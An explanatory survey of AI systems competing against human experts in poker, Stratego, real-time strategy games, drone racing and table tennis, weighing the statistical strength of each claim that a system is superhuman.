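In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock against paper scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1, so their regrets are 1 and 2. The usual rule chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so the program next plays paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. Its opponent adjusts too, and both strategies keep shifting, but their averages over all the rounds approach playing each action a third of the time. In any two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium in the same way.

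The random play of the early rounds can distort the totals for a long time. Pluribus's developers reduced this effect by giving the second round twice the weight of the first, the third round three times the weight, and so on during the early part of training. With this weighting, the first round accounts for about 1/5,000 of the total after 100 rounds, instead of 1/100.

### Libratus and Pluribus

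No-limit hold'em has too many situations for this method to handle one by one, so Brown and Sandholm simplified the game before training. Pluribus considers between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision, and during training it treats similar hands, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight, as identical. Regret minimisation then produces a rough strategy for the whole game, which the developers call the blueprint. During a match, the program calculates a finer strategy for the current situation.

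Their earlier program, Libratus, made this finer calculation only when so little of the hand remained that it could calculate to the end, so it didn't have to guess the value of unfinished positions. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em over 20 days against four specialists, Jimmy Chou, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Daniel McAulay. Each night it extended its blueprint to cover bet sizes they had used against it. Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand, about a fifth of what a player would lose by folding every hand. Between equal players, luck would produce a margin this large in only about one match in 5,000.

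With six players, calculating to the end of the hand takes too much computation. Pluribus stops earlier and assumes that each player can then continue in one of four ways: by following the blueprint, or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. A lopsided strategy does badly in this calculation because opponents can choose the continuation that best exploits it. Pluribus also works out how it would act with every hand it might hold before looking up the action for its actual cards, because opponents could fold whenever it bet if it bet only with the best possible hand.

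Computing Pluribus's blueprint strategy took eight days on a 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors, while AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors against Lee Sedol.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two experiments. In one, five professionals from a group of 13 played against one copy of the program. The group included all four of Libratus's opponents. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played alone against five copies. Carnegie Mellon University describes Elias as the record holder for World Poker Tour titles and Ferguson as the winner of six World Series of Poker events. The table gives margins in thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. The last column is the probability that a program with no real advantage would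 do at least this well.

| Professionals | Hands | Pluribus's margin | Standard error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 13, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Elias alone | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

A margin of 48 is very high for professional six-player poker, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97, which just includes zero. Ferguson's losses could easily have been bad luck. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that Pluribus is better than these professionals, but the evidence for Libratus is much stronger.

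The 13 professionals who played Pluribus also had less opportunity to find a weakness, averaging about 3,800 hands each, compared with 30,000 for each of Libratus's opponents. They did have an incentive to look for one, because Brown and Sandholm divided $50,000 among them according to their results. Brown and Sandholm also gave every player a fixed alias so that the others could study his habits. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents.

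### What the equilibrium guarantee covers

An equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average in two-player poker, but this guarantee doesn't extend to six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm illustrate why with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which several players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different equilibrium and takes her place in it, two of them may end up side by side, and the result is not an equilibrium even though everyone followed an equilibrium strategy.

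In poker, two players can also hurt a third by cooperating, whether or not they intend to. Brown and Sandholm's experiments did not test Pluribus against deliberate collusion. Regret minimisation may not reach an equilibrium with more than two players, so they judged Pluribus by its results. This is a reasonable standard, but those results are weak evidence of how Pluribus would do against opponents who play very differently from these 15 professionals.

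With two players, the guarantee covers only an exact equilibrium of the real game. Libratus had an approximate solution to a simplified game, and the counter-strategies of Lisý and Bowling show that such approximations can fail badly. The two-player game with fixed bet sizes is small enough that Bowling and colleagues were able to announce in 2015 that they had essentially solved it, meaning that even a perfect opponent could not gain a noticeable edge over their program in a lifetime of play.

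After Pluribus, research on poker slowed. Brown said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that he was ending his work on the game because six-player hold'em had been "the final milestone". He and Sandholm kept the code private because people play poker for money online. In 2020 Brown and other colleagues published a method for combining deep learning with search in two-player poker. Professionals now study with commercial programs that calculate near-equilibrium strategies. No later match against professionals appears to have been as large as those of Libratus and Pluribus, and recent public contests have mostly tested language models, which are far weaker. It is less clear whether AI can beat the best humans at bridge. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) notes that a program beat world champions in 2022, but in a simplified version without bidding, which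 partners use to exchange information about their cards.

### DeepNash: strong results against an uncertain field

In Stratego, a player wins by capturing the opponent's flag, and each piece's identity stays hidden until it fights another piece. Pluribus can plan for every hand a poker player might hold, but Stratego pieces can be arranged in far too many ways for a program to plan for each one. Gabriele Farina, who helped develop the strongest current Stratego program, said that poker techniques could not scale to that many possibilities, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026).

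Google DeepMind (2022) instead built a program, DeepNash, that did not use tree search. DeepMind trained a neural network through self-play, and DeepNash chose its moves directly from the network's output. In games with hidden information, ordinary self-play tends to cycle, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. To stop this cycling, DeepMind penalised the network for moving too far from a reference strategy. Once the network's strategy stabilised, it became the new reference, and the process was repeated.

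In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego games on Gravon, a website for online board games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this put it third in the site's ranking. This 84% win rate might be close to the maximum. In the LessWrong thread *deepmind on stratego an imperfect information game*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had not played the game much, guessed that a reasonably strong player who took big risks could beat a perfect opponent 10–20% of the time.

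DeepNash's opponents on Gravon were weaker than the ranking suggests. Sokota and colleagues, who later built a rival program, point out that most players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses it might repeat. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, where players did know, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. It lost to most of its highest-ranked opponents, including the Dutch champion Pim Niemeijer. Google DeepMind declined a match against Sokota and colleagues' program because DeepNash's code no longer worked, so nobody has compared the two directly.

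### Ataraxos: searching through sampled positions

In November 2025, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues claimed in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* to have reached a "vastly superhuman level" for a few thousand dollars. In the abstract of the revised version, published in *Nature* on 1 October 2026, they dropped the word "vastly" and claimed the first superhuman result in the game's history.

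The Stratego program Ataraxos uses separate networks for arranging its pieces, moving them and predicting the opponent's hidden pieces. The setup network fills the starting squares one at a time. The move network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. Both learned through self-play, with large changes to the networks early on and smaller ones later. The researchers also rewarded unpredictability, strongly at first and less as training went on. When they withdrew this reward too fast, the program improved quickly and then stalled, often with a style that was easy to exploit.

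The belief network predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. It trained on games that the finished program had played against itself, where the researchers could give it the true answers. During a match, Ataraxos chooses a move in four steps:

1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, with likelier arrangements coming up more often.
2. For each move it is considering, the program plays on from these imagined positions for up to 40 turns, counting both sides. The move network chooses for both players.
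3. It averages the move network's estimates of the result over the positions it reaches.
4. It raises the probability of moves with good averages, with a penalty for straying far from the move network's original probabilities. It then picks a move at random from the new probabilities.

In the match against Niemeijer, the program played out 1,000 continuations per move, which took about 1.26 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor. On the researchers' own Elo scale, this search raised its rating from 2095 to 2218, enough for an expected score of about 67% against the version without search. When the researchers removed the penalty in the last step, which keeps the search close to the move network, the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network alone. The search had learned to exploit habits of its simulated opponent that other opponents didn't share.

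This method takes much less computation than planning for every possible arrangement, but it is less precise. The belief network assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, but people play differently. The researchers tried to make the network more tolerant of unfamiliar play by randomly switching off parts of it during training.

Ataraxos's developers trained its move and setup networks for a week on 16 graphics processors and its belief network for four days on four processors. Renting this hardware at 2025 prices would cost less than $8,000, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. They estimate that DeepNash's training would cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on one DeepNash developer's memory of how long it took. The number of games used in training is a firmer comparison, at about 160 million for Ataraxos and 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

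### Niemeijer's twenty games

Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the world's top-ranked player. He played Ataraxos on Strategus, the main website for competitive Stratego, in July 2025. Each player had 15 minutes per game, and the clock ran only after the first three seconds of each move. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

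Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, drew 4 and lost 1. Its score of 85% corresponds to an Elo lead of about 300 points. If the two had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. This calculation ignores the draws and treats the games as independent, which they were not. The score is still extraordinary for Stratego, where top players have to take risks and seldom beat one another by much. The former world champion Vincent de Boer thought that playing a fixed strategy was a large handicap for the program, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of all 20 games.

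Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the world championship that August, playing anyone at the event who wanted a game. These games add a wider range of opponents, but the evidence on performance against elite players in full-size Stratego still comes mainly from games against one man.

Three of the world's top four players of Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side, each played 50 games against Ataraxos without search. It beat Axel Hangg 29–17 and Sébastien Crot 36–12, with the remaining games drawn, but its 26–21 result against Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, could easily have been luck. The version with search then beat Niemeijer 31–14, with five draws, even though he had already seen 50 games of a very similar style. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would do this well only about 1% of the time. It is probably superhuman at Barrage too, though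 by a smaller margin.

Players who studied Ataraxos's games noticed that it often puts valuable pieces near the front and hides its flag in back corners that people find hard to defend. It makes some bluffs that these players consider far too risky and uses some common bluffs sparingly. When it is behind, it stalls and harasses its opponent so persistently that some players call it rude. It accepts early draws when attacking would put it at a disadvantage, as it did in the eleventh game against Niemeijer.

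Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game, so an unbeatable strategy exists in principle, but nobody can calculate how close Ataraxos comes to it. Niemeijer had 20 games to look for a weakness. Ataraxos's code is public, so researchers could train an attacker against it, as they did against KataGo, but no one appears to have done so.

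## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Generals.io: real-time strategy games

Stratego players take turns, so they have time to think through a bluff. In a real-time strategy game, both sides gather resources, raise armies and fight at the same time, and a player who stops to think falls behind. In 2019, programs beat the world champions at Dota 2 and reached the top league in StarCraft II. The most thorough recent test used Generals.io, a much simpler game.

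### What real time adds

Players in a real-time game choose their actions without seeing what the opponent is choosing at that moment, as in rock-paper-scissors. In most of these games, a "fog of war" also hides the parts of the map that are not close to a player's own units and buildings, so a player who sees an army march into the fog has to remember it and guess where it went.

These games also involve far more decisions than board games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes games of about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second. The program acted on every fourth frame, making about 20,000 decisions a game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. At a typical moment it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. Each program in this section uses a neural network to choose actions directly from what it observes,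 without searching through possible continuations during play. Training such a network is hard because it has to learn from a single win or loss which of several thousand decisions were good.

Fast, accurate control of units can also win games. Suppose two soldiers fight two others, each with 10 points of health and dealing 1 point of damage a second, and both sides concentrate their fire on one target. Each side loses one soldier after 5 seconds and the other after 15, so the fight is a draw. Now suppose one player pulls her wounded soldier out of range just before it dies, without interrupting its shooting, so that the enemy has to switch targets. After 5 seconds she still has two soldiers shooting, while her opponent has one. She kills that one 5 seconds later, and both her soldiers survive because they have taken only 15 points of damage between them. Her plan was no better than her opponent's,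 but she made one small movement at the right moment. A program that can do this for dozens of units at once may beat people with a better understanding of the game.

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities and makes it stronger by collecting gold and buying items. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, ran five copies of the same network, one for each hero.

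OpenAI trained OpenAI Five between June 2018 and April 2019. The program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the other 20% against older ones. The developers rewarded it for winning and for intermediate successes such as collecting resources, and subtracted whatever rewards the opposing team earned. Training took 180 days and used up to 1,536 graphics processors to update the network. The developers kept altering the program and adding parts of the game during training, and the game's publisher occasionally changed the rules. To avoid starting again after such changes, the developers found a way to transfer a trained network to a new set-up, which they did more than twenty times. They switched to a new version of the game only eight days before the match against the world champions. By then the program had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota, according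 to TechCentral's *AI beats e-sports world champions for the first time* (2019).

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. An earlier version had lost at the game's biggest tournament in 2018.

The match used a restricted version of Dota 2. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17. This left about 4.9 million ways to fill two teams of five, compared with about 22 quadrillion in the full game. Professionals spend years learning how heroes combine, and most of that knowledge did not apply. OpenAI also removed several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time. Hand-written rules, not the network, set the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities.

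If the two teams were equally good, the program would still beat OG 2–0 a quarter of the time, so the match alone is weak evidence that OpenAI Five was the better team. One match also couldn't show how the program would handle unusual play, so from 18 to 21 April Berner and colleagues let anyone challenge it online. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams. They counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, since people often quit when they were losing or disliked the choice of heroes. Without those games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99%.

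Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so 13 of those were repeat wins. This suggests that a few teams had found methods they could repeat. They had only four days to play before OpenAI retired the program from competition, so nobody could find out whether those methods would have spread to other players, as the ring attack on KataGo did.

OpenAI Five was far better than the public at this restricted version of Dota 2, and it beat the best team in the world twice in a day. Its developers' claim of superhuman performance is plausible for this version, but they didn't show it for the full game.

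### AlphaStar and its training league

StarCraft II players mine resources, construct buildings, choose which of many types of unit to produce, and command their units individually or in groups. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each.

Many viewers objected that AlphaStar had won through mechanical skill rather than strategy. It averaged fewer actions per minute than the professionals, but nearly all of its actions were useful, while human players make many redundant clicks. In the middle of a battle, it briefly acted much faster than a person can. It could also see everything visible on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera around. Komincz won a further game, played live, against a version that had to use a camera.

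DeepMind then tightened the conditions by requiring AlphaStar to use a camera view and limiting it to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that this version reached Grandmaster, the highest league on the game's official ladder, with all three races and rated above 99.8% of ranked players. The cap prevented the most extreme bursts of actions, but because it was measured over five seconds, the program could still save actions for the first moments of a fight. Grandmaster also includes about 200 players in each region, so reaching it doesn't show that AlphaStar could beat the best of them.

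AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games and then improved in what its developers called a league. Self-play can cycle in StarCraft as it does in Stratego: a program may learn a slow economic strategy and forget how to stop an early attack. The league therefore kept many opponents in play at once, and Straka and colleagues list the three kinds it contained:

- Main agents tried to beat everyone. They played against themselves and against saved copies of other agents, meeting the copies that beat them more often than the rest.
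- Main exploiters played only against the main agents and looked for weaknesses in them. They didn't need to be good at StarCraft generally.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole.

The league regularly saved frozen copies of its agents and added them to the pool of opponents. A main exploiter was much like the attacker that researchers later trained against KataGo, but its target learned from its defeats. OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against older versions of itself, which served the same purpose with less compute but did not involve training an agent to look for weaknesses.

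### Generals.io: winning without a league

Generals.io takes about a minute to learn. Each player starts with one square, the "general", on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, and wins by capturing the enemy's general. Generals and captured castles produce one unit every second turn, and every 50 turns each ordinary square a player owns also produces one. A move sends all but one of the units on a square, or half of them, to a neighbouring square. When armies meet, the smaller number is subtracted from the larger. Players see only their own squares and the ones next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. A turn lasts half a second, and both players move at the same time.

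These rules create strategic choices. Capturing a castle uses up 40 to 50 units, which weakens the attacker for a while but speeds up growth later. An army can also slip through the fog and reach the enemy's general from behind while the defenders are elsewhere.

Straka and colleagues' agent trained only against its current version, and its only reward was the final result of each game. After each batch of games, the training method estimated how much better or worse each move had turned out than the network had predicted. It then made the moves that turned out better more likely and those that turned out worse less likely, while limiting how much one update could change the network.

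A network that starts with random moves almost never captures a general 17 or more steps away, so at first it would have had almost no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore began with the two generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60% of its games against an opponent moving at random.

The researchers also made training faster. In many positions the game is already decided and no move makes much difference, so they trained on only the quarter of moves whose results differed most from expectations. This cut the time for a round of training from about 20 seconds to 9. They also built a new simulator that could play 42.8 million turns a second on one graphics processor, compared with 8,800 for the previous simulator on a 64-thread computer. When they replayed 10,000 games by ladder players in it, every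 square matched the real game on every turn. For the final system, they used a running average of about the last thousand networks from training. At the end of training, this average was 32 Elo points stronger than the last network, enough to score about 55% against it. The final training run took seven days on four graphics processors.

*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes how Straka's earlier agent first imitated human games and then practised against itself. It became extremely aggressive and reached the top 100, but people who could defend and build a lasting advantage beat it. He got it into the top 25 by rewarding it for gaining land, units and castles and by training it against a pool of three past versions. For the new agent, he dropped the imitation, the extra rewards and the pool, and relied on far more practice.

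Extra rewards speed up learning at first. In a smaller experiment, agents trained with them were 150 Elo points ahead of the others after 24 hours and about 90 ahead after 48. The researchers expect the lead to keep shrinking with more training, but they didn't run the comparison at full scale. They also didn't train a version with a league, so their result shows that a program can become the best player of this game without one, but not whether a league would have made it stronger.

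### Two months on the ladder

From 8 April to 8 June 2026 the agent played on the game's public ladder, where the site matched it with opponents. It ran on a laptop without a graphics card and did not change during the two months. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. Against humans with a rating of at least 100, the strongest group, it won 110 games and lost 48.

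Its records against the two strongest humans, 189–67 and 32–18, include games up to 20 September. Both players knew they were facing a program. The first, who plays as Mithraaaa, had 256 games in which to find a weakness in an agent that never adapted, and still lost about three quarters of them. The evidence that the agent is stronger than the second, shimatetsu, is weaker than the total suggests. During the two months the agent led 25–17, and a player of equal strength would do at least that well about 14% of the time. The agent won seven of the eight later games.

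The agent lost 40 of its 346 games against people rated below 80. A chess program as far ahead of its opponents would lose almost none. Some of the agent's losses were probably bad luck, since a player can send an army blindly into the fog and happen to find the general. A win rate of about 70% or 80% may therefore reflect a larger advantage in skill in Generals.io than in chess.

### Whether the ratings were right

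First place on a ladder depends partly on how the site calculates ratings. Generals.io estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, then displays the estimate minus three times the uncertainty. Two players with the same estimated skill of 120 but uncertainties of 2 and 5 would have displayed ratings of 114 and 105. Uncertainty falls as a player plays more games, so a program that plays constantly gets a higher rating than an equally good person who plays occasionally. The site does not publish the uncertainties, and a player with several accounts has several ratings.

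Straka and colleagues therefore collected all 173,776 ranked games from the two months, combined accounts when the owner confirmed them, and calculated new ratings for 14,616 players from a common starting point. For the Elo ratings they used the standard rule

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Beating an equal opponent adds 5 points when K is 10 and 20 points when K is 40. A large K makes ratings follow recent form, while a small one averages over more games. The researchers tried three values and estimated the role of luck by repeatedly resampling whole days of play.

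| K | Games a rating mainly reflects | Agent's lead | Chance that another player is at least as high | Same, among players with 100 or more games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 40 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | About 20 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | About 10 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

The agent came first each time, but with K at 40 its lead could easily be due to luck. That setting is poorly suited to a player with over a thousand games, and the international chess federation uses K = 10 for its strongest players. The agent also came first under OpenSkill, the site's rating system, with a 97.7% to 99.3% chance of being better than everyone else who had played at least 100 games.

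Those percentages depend on how the calculation treats people who stop playing. When the researchers assumed that uncertainty about a player grows after two days away, the chance fell to between 65% and 72%. The agent still had the highest estimated skill, but an inactive player might have been better than their old rating indicated. The ten weekly standings don't settle the matter either, because they all come from one continuous run by the same agent and so aren't independent tests. The best evidence that the agent is superhuman is its record against strong opponents, especially the 256 games against Mithraaaa.

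The agent soon lost first place. Straka and his colleagues published the code and the simulator, other people built on them, and by the time he wrote his account the agent was second on the ladder. He thinks some of the newer programs are arguably ahead of it.

### Planning or speed?

OpenAI Five could give each hero 7.5 orders a second, or 450 a minute, and at every step it received data on everything its team could see. Berner and colleagues don't think differences in how people and the program perceived the game biased the comparison significantly. They may be right about long-term strategy, but fights in Dota 2 can depend on fractions of a second, and OG didn't also play a version with slower reactions for comparison. AlphaStar's case is similar, though its limit on actions was stricter and the claim made for it was weaker.

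Generals.io limits speed much more tightly. Each player gets one move per half-second turn, so neither the agent nor its opponent can make more than 120 moves a minute. The agent still has some advantage, because it usually needed only 32 milliseconds to choose a move and never presses the wrong key, while a person has to look, decide and press a key before the turn ends. The programmer of Human.exe, previously the strongest hand-written program, particularly admired how the agent moved its troops in complicated situations, which depends partly on precision.

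The researchers also found evidence that the agent reasons about what it cannot see. They divided the board into 64 blocks and measured which ones different components of the network gave most weight to. After the armies had met but before the agent had seen the enemy's general, one component focused most strongly on the block containing the general 32% of the time, and on that block or one beside it 79% of the time. Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%. In one game the focus narrowed further while nothing happened, perhaps because an enemy who started nearby would already have attacked. The researchers note that they haven't shown that the agent uses this information to choose its moves. Still, of the three programs, the Generals.io agent provides the best evidence that a machine can beat people at real-time strategy without acting much faster than they do.

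The Generals.io result is weaker evidence about StarCraft. Generals.io has one kind of unit and one move per turn, and players choose no technologies or buildings. A StarCraft player has to choose both while separately controlling many units of different kinds, and the possible strategies may form more of the cycles that AlphaStar's league was meant to break. Plain self-play on four graphics processors might not work there. StarCraft also rewards precise control much more, so if a program won without strict limits on its speed, people would again argue about why it won.

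A match proposed for 2026 would have tested this. In November 2025 Elon Musk said that Grok 5, a planned general-purpose model from his company xAI, could beat the best human team at League of Legends, a game similar to Dota 2. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reports that under his conditions Grok would watch a monitor through a camera with normal human eyesight, and would react and click no faster than a professional. T1, the reigning world champions, accepted on social media. Their star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said that a match would be pointless if the program could dodge every attack instantly, according to NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的*. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* cites Business Insider's sources as saying that xAI had a team teaching Grok the game. No date had been set by April 2026, and the match does not appear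 to have taken place as of early October.

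## Table tennis and drone racing: machines against athletes

The Generals.io agent practised in a fast, exact copy of its game, but nobody can build such a copy of a spinning ball or a racing drone. A real robot practises no faster than a person and breaks things when it goes wrong, so developers still do most of the training in simulation and then have to deal with the differences between simulation and reality. This is a large part of why machines took longer to compete with athletes than with chess or Go players. An autonomous drone first won races against champion pilots in 2022, and a table tennis robot first beat a professional in December 2025.

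### The gap between simulator and reality

A drone-racing group at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) first trained a neural network to imitate mathematically optimal flights, a method that researchers at the European Space Agency (ESA) had developed for steering spacecraft. According to ESA (2025), the network flew perfectly in simulation but crashed the real drone. The group kept improving its model of the drone, but a "reality gap" always remained between the model and the real drone.

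Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trace this gap to two main causes. A real drone doesn't move exactly as the simulated one does, and noisy sensors give the network only a rough estimate of the drone's position. Small errors matter at racing speed because a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers a metre in 50 milliseconds, and the gates may be only 1.5 metres wide.

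The TU Delft group switched to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a score, and randomised the simulator. The group varied properties such as the drone's thrust and motor response time, mostly by up to 40% or 50% (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). A network that has practised on many slightly different drones is more likely to cope with the real one. On the group's fastest real lap, some of the measured forces and motor speeds differed from the model's values by more than 30%, and the drone stayed under control. The simulator predicted completion times well but crashes poorly, because it didn't accurately reproduce the vision system's errors.

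Kaufmann and colleagues instead fitted the simulator to real flights. They flew their drone, Swift, around the track while a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras, recorded its true position. They then measured how far the drone's motion departed from the simulator's prediction and how far its estimate of its own position departed from the true one. The errors in motion were largely repeatable, so the researchers added a correction to the simulator that predicts the same error in similar circumstances. The errors in the position estimate were partly random, so they added random errors of a similar kind. They then continued training in the corrected simulator. Such corrections apply only to one drone, one track and one set of sensors.

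Sony AI, which developed the table tennis robot Ace, also combines physical formulas with corrections learned from data to simulate the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) explains that for a long time the simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast shots. The team noticed only when stronger opponents began hitting harder smashes, which dropped later than the model predicted.

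The simulator can also supply information that no real sensor could. During training, a second network, called a critic, evaluates how well Ace's control network is doing. The critic receives exact information about the simulated ball, while the control network receives only the kind of noisy measurements it will get in a match. Training with this critic, the control network learned to combine its measurements and anticipate where the ball would go. Ace doesn't need the critic after training. Peter Dürr, the project's leader, had not believed that this approach would work on a physical robot.

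### How Ace returns a ball

Ace is a custom-built robot arm with a racket at the end. It returns a ball in five steps:

1. Nine cameras around the court photograph the ball 200 times a second, and software combines their views to locate it to within millimetres. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 10 centimetres between photographs.
2. Three more cameras follow the ball through moving mirrors and telephoto lenses. Their sensors register only changes in brightness, which lets them track the printed logo as the ball turns and measure its spin up to 700 times a second. Spin bends the ball's flight and changes its bounce.
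3. The software chooses the type of shot. In the 2026 version it picks one of three directions and one of three kinds of spin, varying its choice so that opponents cannot predict it.
4. The control network works out how the arm should move. The system runs 1,000 control cycles a second, so it can adjust the swing as new measurements arrive.
5. The arm's eight joints carry out the stroke. Dürr told Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) that a competitive shot needs at least this many: three for the racket's position, two for its angle and three for the speed and strength of the shot.

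Information about the ball takes about 10 milliseconds to reach the robot's controller, and the robot's total delay is 20.2 milliseconds. Sony puts the delay for elite human players at about 230 milliseconds. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels about 40 centimetres during the robot's delay and 4.6 metres during the player's, which is longer than the table. A person therefore has to start moving before seeing much of the ball's flight.

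Serving is a separate problem. Ace has one arm, so it tosses the ball from a cup. Its developers use a computer search to find serves with high speed and spin, try the best ones on the real robot, and discard those that fail.

### The published matches of April 2025

The peer-reviewed evidence comes from matches in April 2025, which Dürr and his colleagues reported in *Nature* a year later. Ace played under international rules, with licensed umpires, against five "elite" players and two professionals from Japanese leagues. The elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained an average of 20 hours a week, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*.

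Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both against the professionals. It won 7 of 13 individual games against the elite players and 1 of 7 against the professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. Ace was therefore about as good as these elite players and clearly worse than the two professionals.

Ace's strengths were variety and consistency more than power. People scored mostly with fast topspin shots, and their winning shots were stronger than their average ones. Ace scored in several ways, and its winning shots differed little from the rest. It also won 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who won a combined eight from theirs, according to Sony AI (2026). It returned more than 75% of balls spinning at up to 450 radians a second, or about 72 revolutions a second. That is a record for a competitive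 robot, but Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* notes that spin in the sport can exceed 160 revolutions a second.

### Sony's later matches against professionals

The later results come from Sony's own announcements, and no independent reviewers appear to have checked them. In December 2025, Ace beat two elite players and one of two professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) then reports matches against eight professionals with current or recent world rankings, all playing Ace for the first time. The table uses the separate women's and men's world rankings.

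| Player | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Share of matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 17 February | 100% | No |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 26 February | 75% | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 4 March | 0% | No |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 25 March | 100% | Yes |
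| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 25 March | 33.3% | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 25 March | 50% | Yes |
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 21 April | 100% | Yes |

Sony lists scores for 24 matches, of which Ace won 17. Six of its seven losses were against men. Ono, the man with the lowest career-best ranking, won all three of his matches, two weeks before Ace beat Okano. Hirano, a former world number five and two-time Olympic team silver medallist, lost both of her matches.

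Hirano thought Ace could rank in the world's top ten among women and around 50th among men. She said it made no mistakes in steady rallies, but that a man with a better serve or more power might break through its defence. This is consistent with Sony's measurements, which showed that Ace hit the ball about as fast as these professionals but could not match their most extreme spin. But her estimate for the men's game looks generous, since Ace won only two of its five umpired matches against Ryuzaki and Igarashi, neither of whom ever ranked above 99th.

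Sony claims that Ace is "capable of consistently outperforming professional players". The results so far support this for the women it played, but not for the men. Five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without external umpires, although Sony states elsewhere in the same account that licensed umpires officiated all the matches. Four games ended 11–10, whereas the standard rules require a two-point lead, so Sony probably used a shortened tie-break. This makes little difference to the overall picture.

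The first-time opponents also had little chance to look for weaknesses. Hirano said she normally reads a human opponent's emotions and expectations, but couldn't do this with Ace. Mayuka Taira, the professional who lost to it in December, found it "impossible to sense what kind of shots it dislikes", according to Futurism's *New AI-Powered Robot Can Destroy Human Champions at Ping Pong*. Dürr acknowledged that professionals are still very good at adapting to an opponent. Shiomi did worse in her second session than in her first, but Ace's developers were still improving it, so she may have faced a stronger robot. Nobody has given a professional several weeks to practise against a version of Ace that doesn't change, which would be the most likely way to find a weakness like KataGo's.

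### Do the cameras make the match unfair?

John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, objected that Ace's vision system leaves a two-eyed human little chance. Sony had "used sledgehammer techniques", he told O'Brien (2026) in *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, replied that a superhuman robot would be easy to build if it could simply fire the ball faster than anyone could return it. Sony had tried to keep Ace's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's, so that it would have to win by how well it played.

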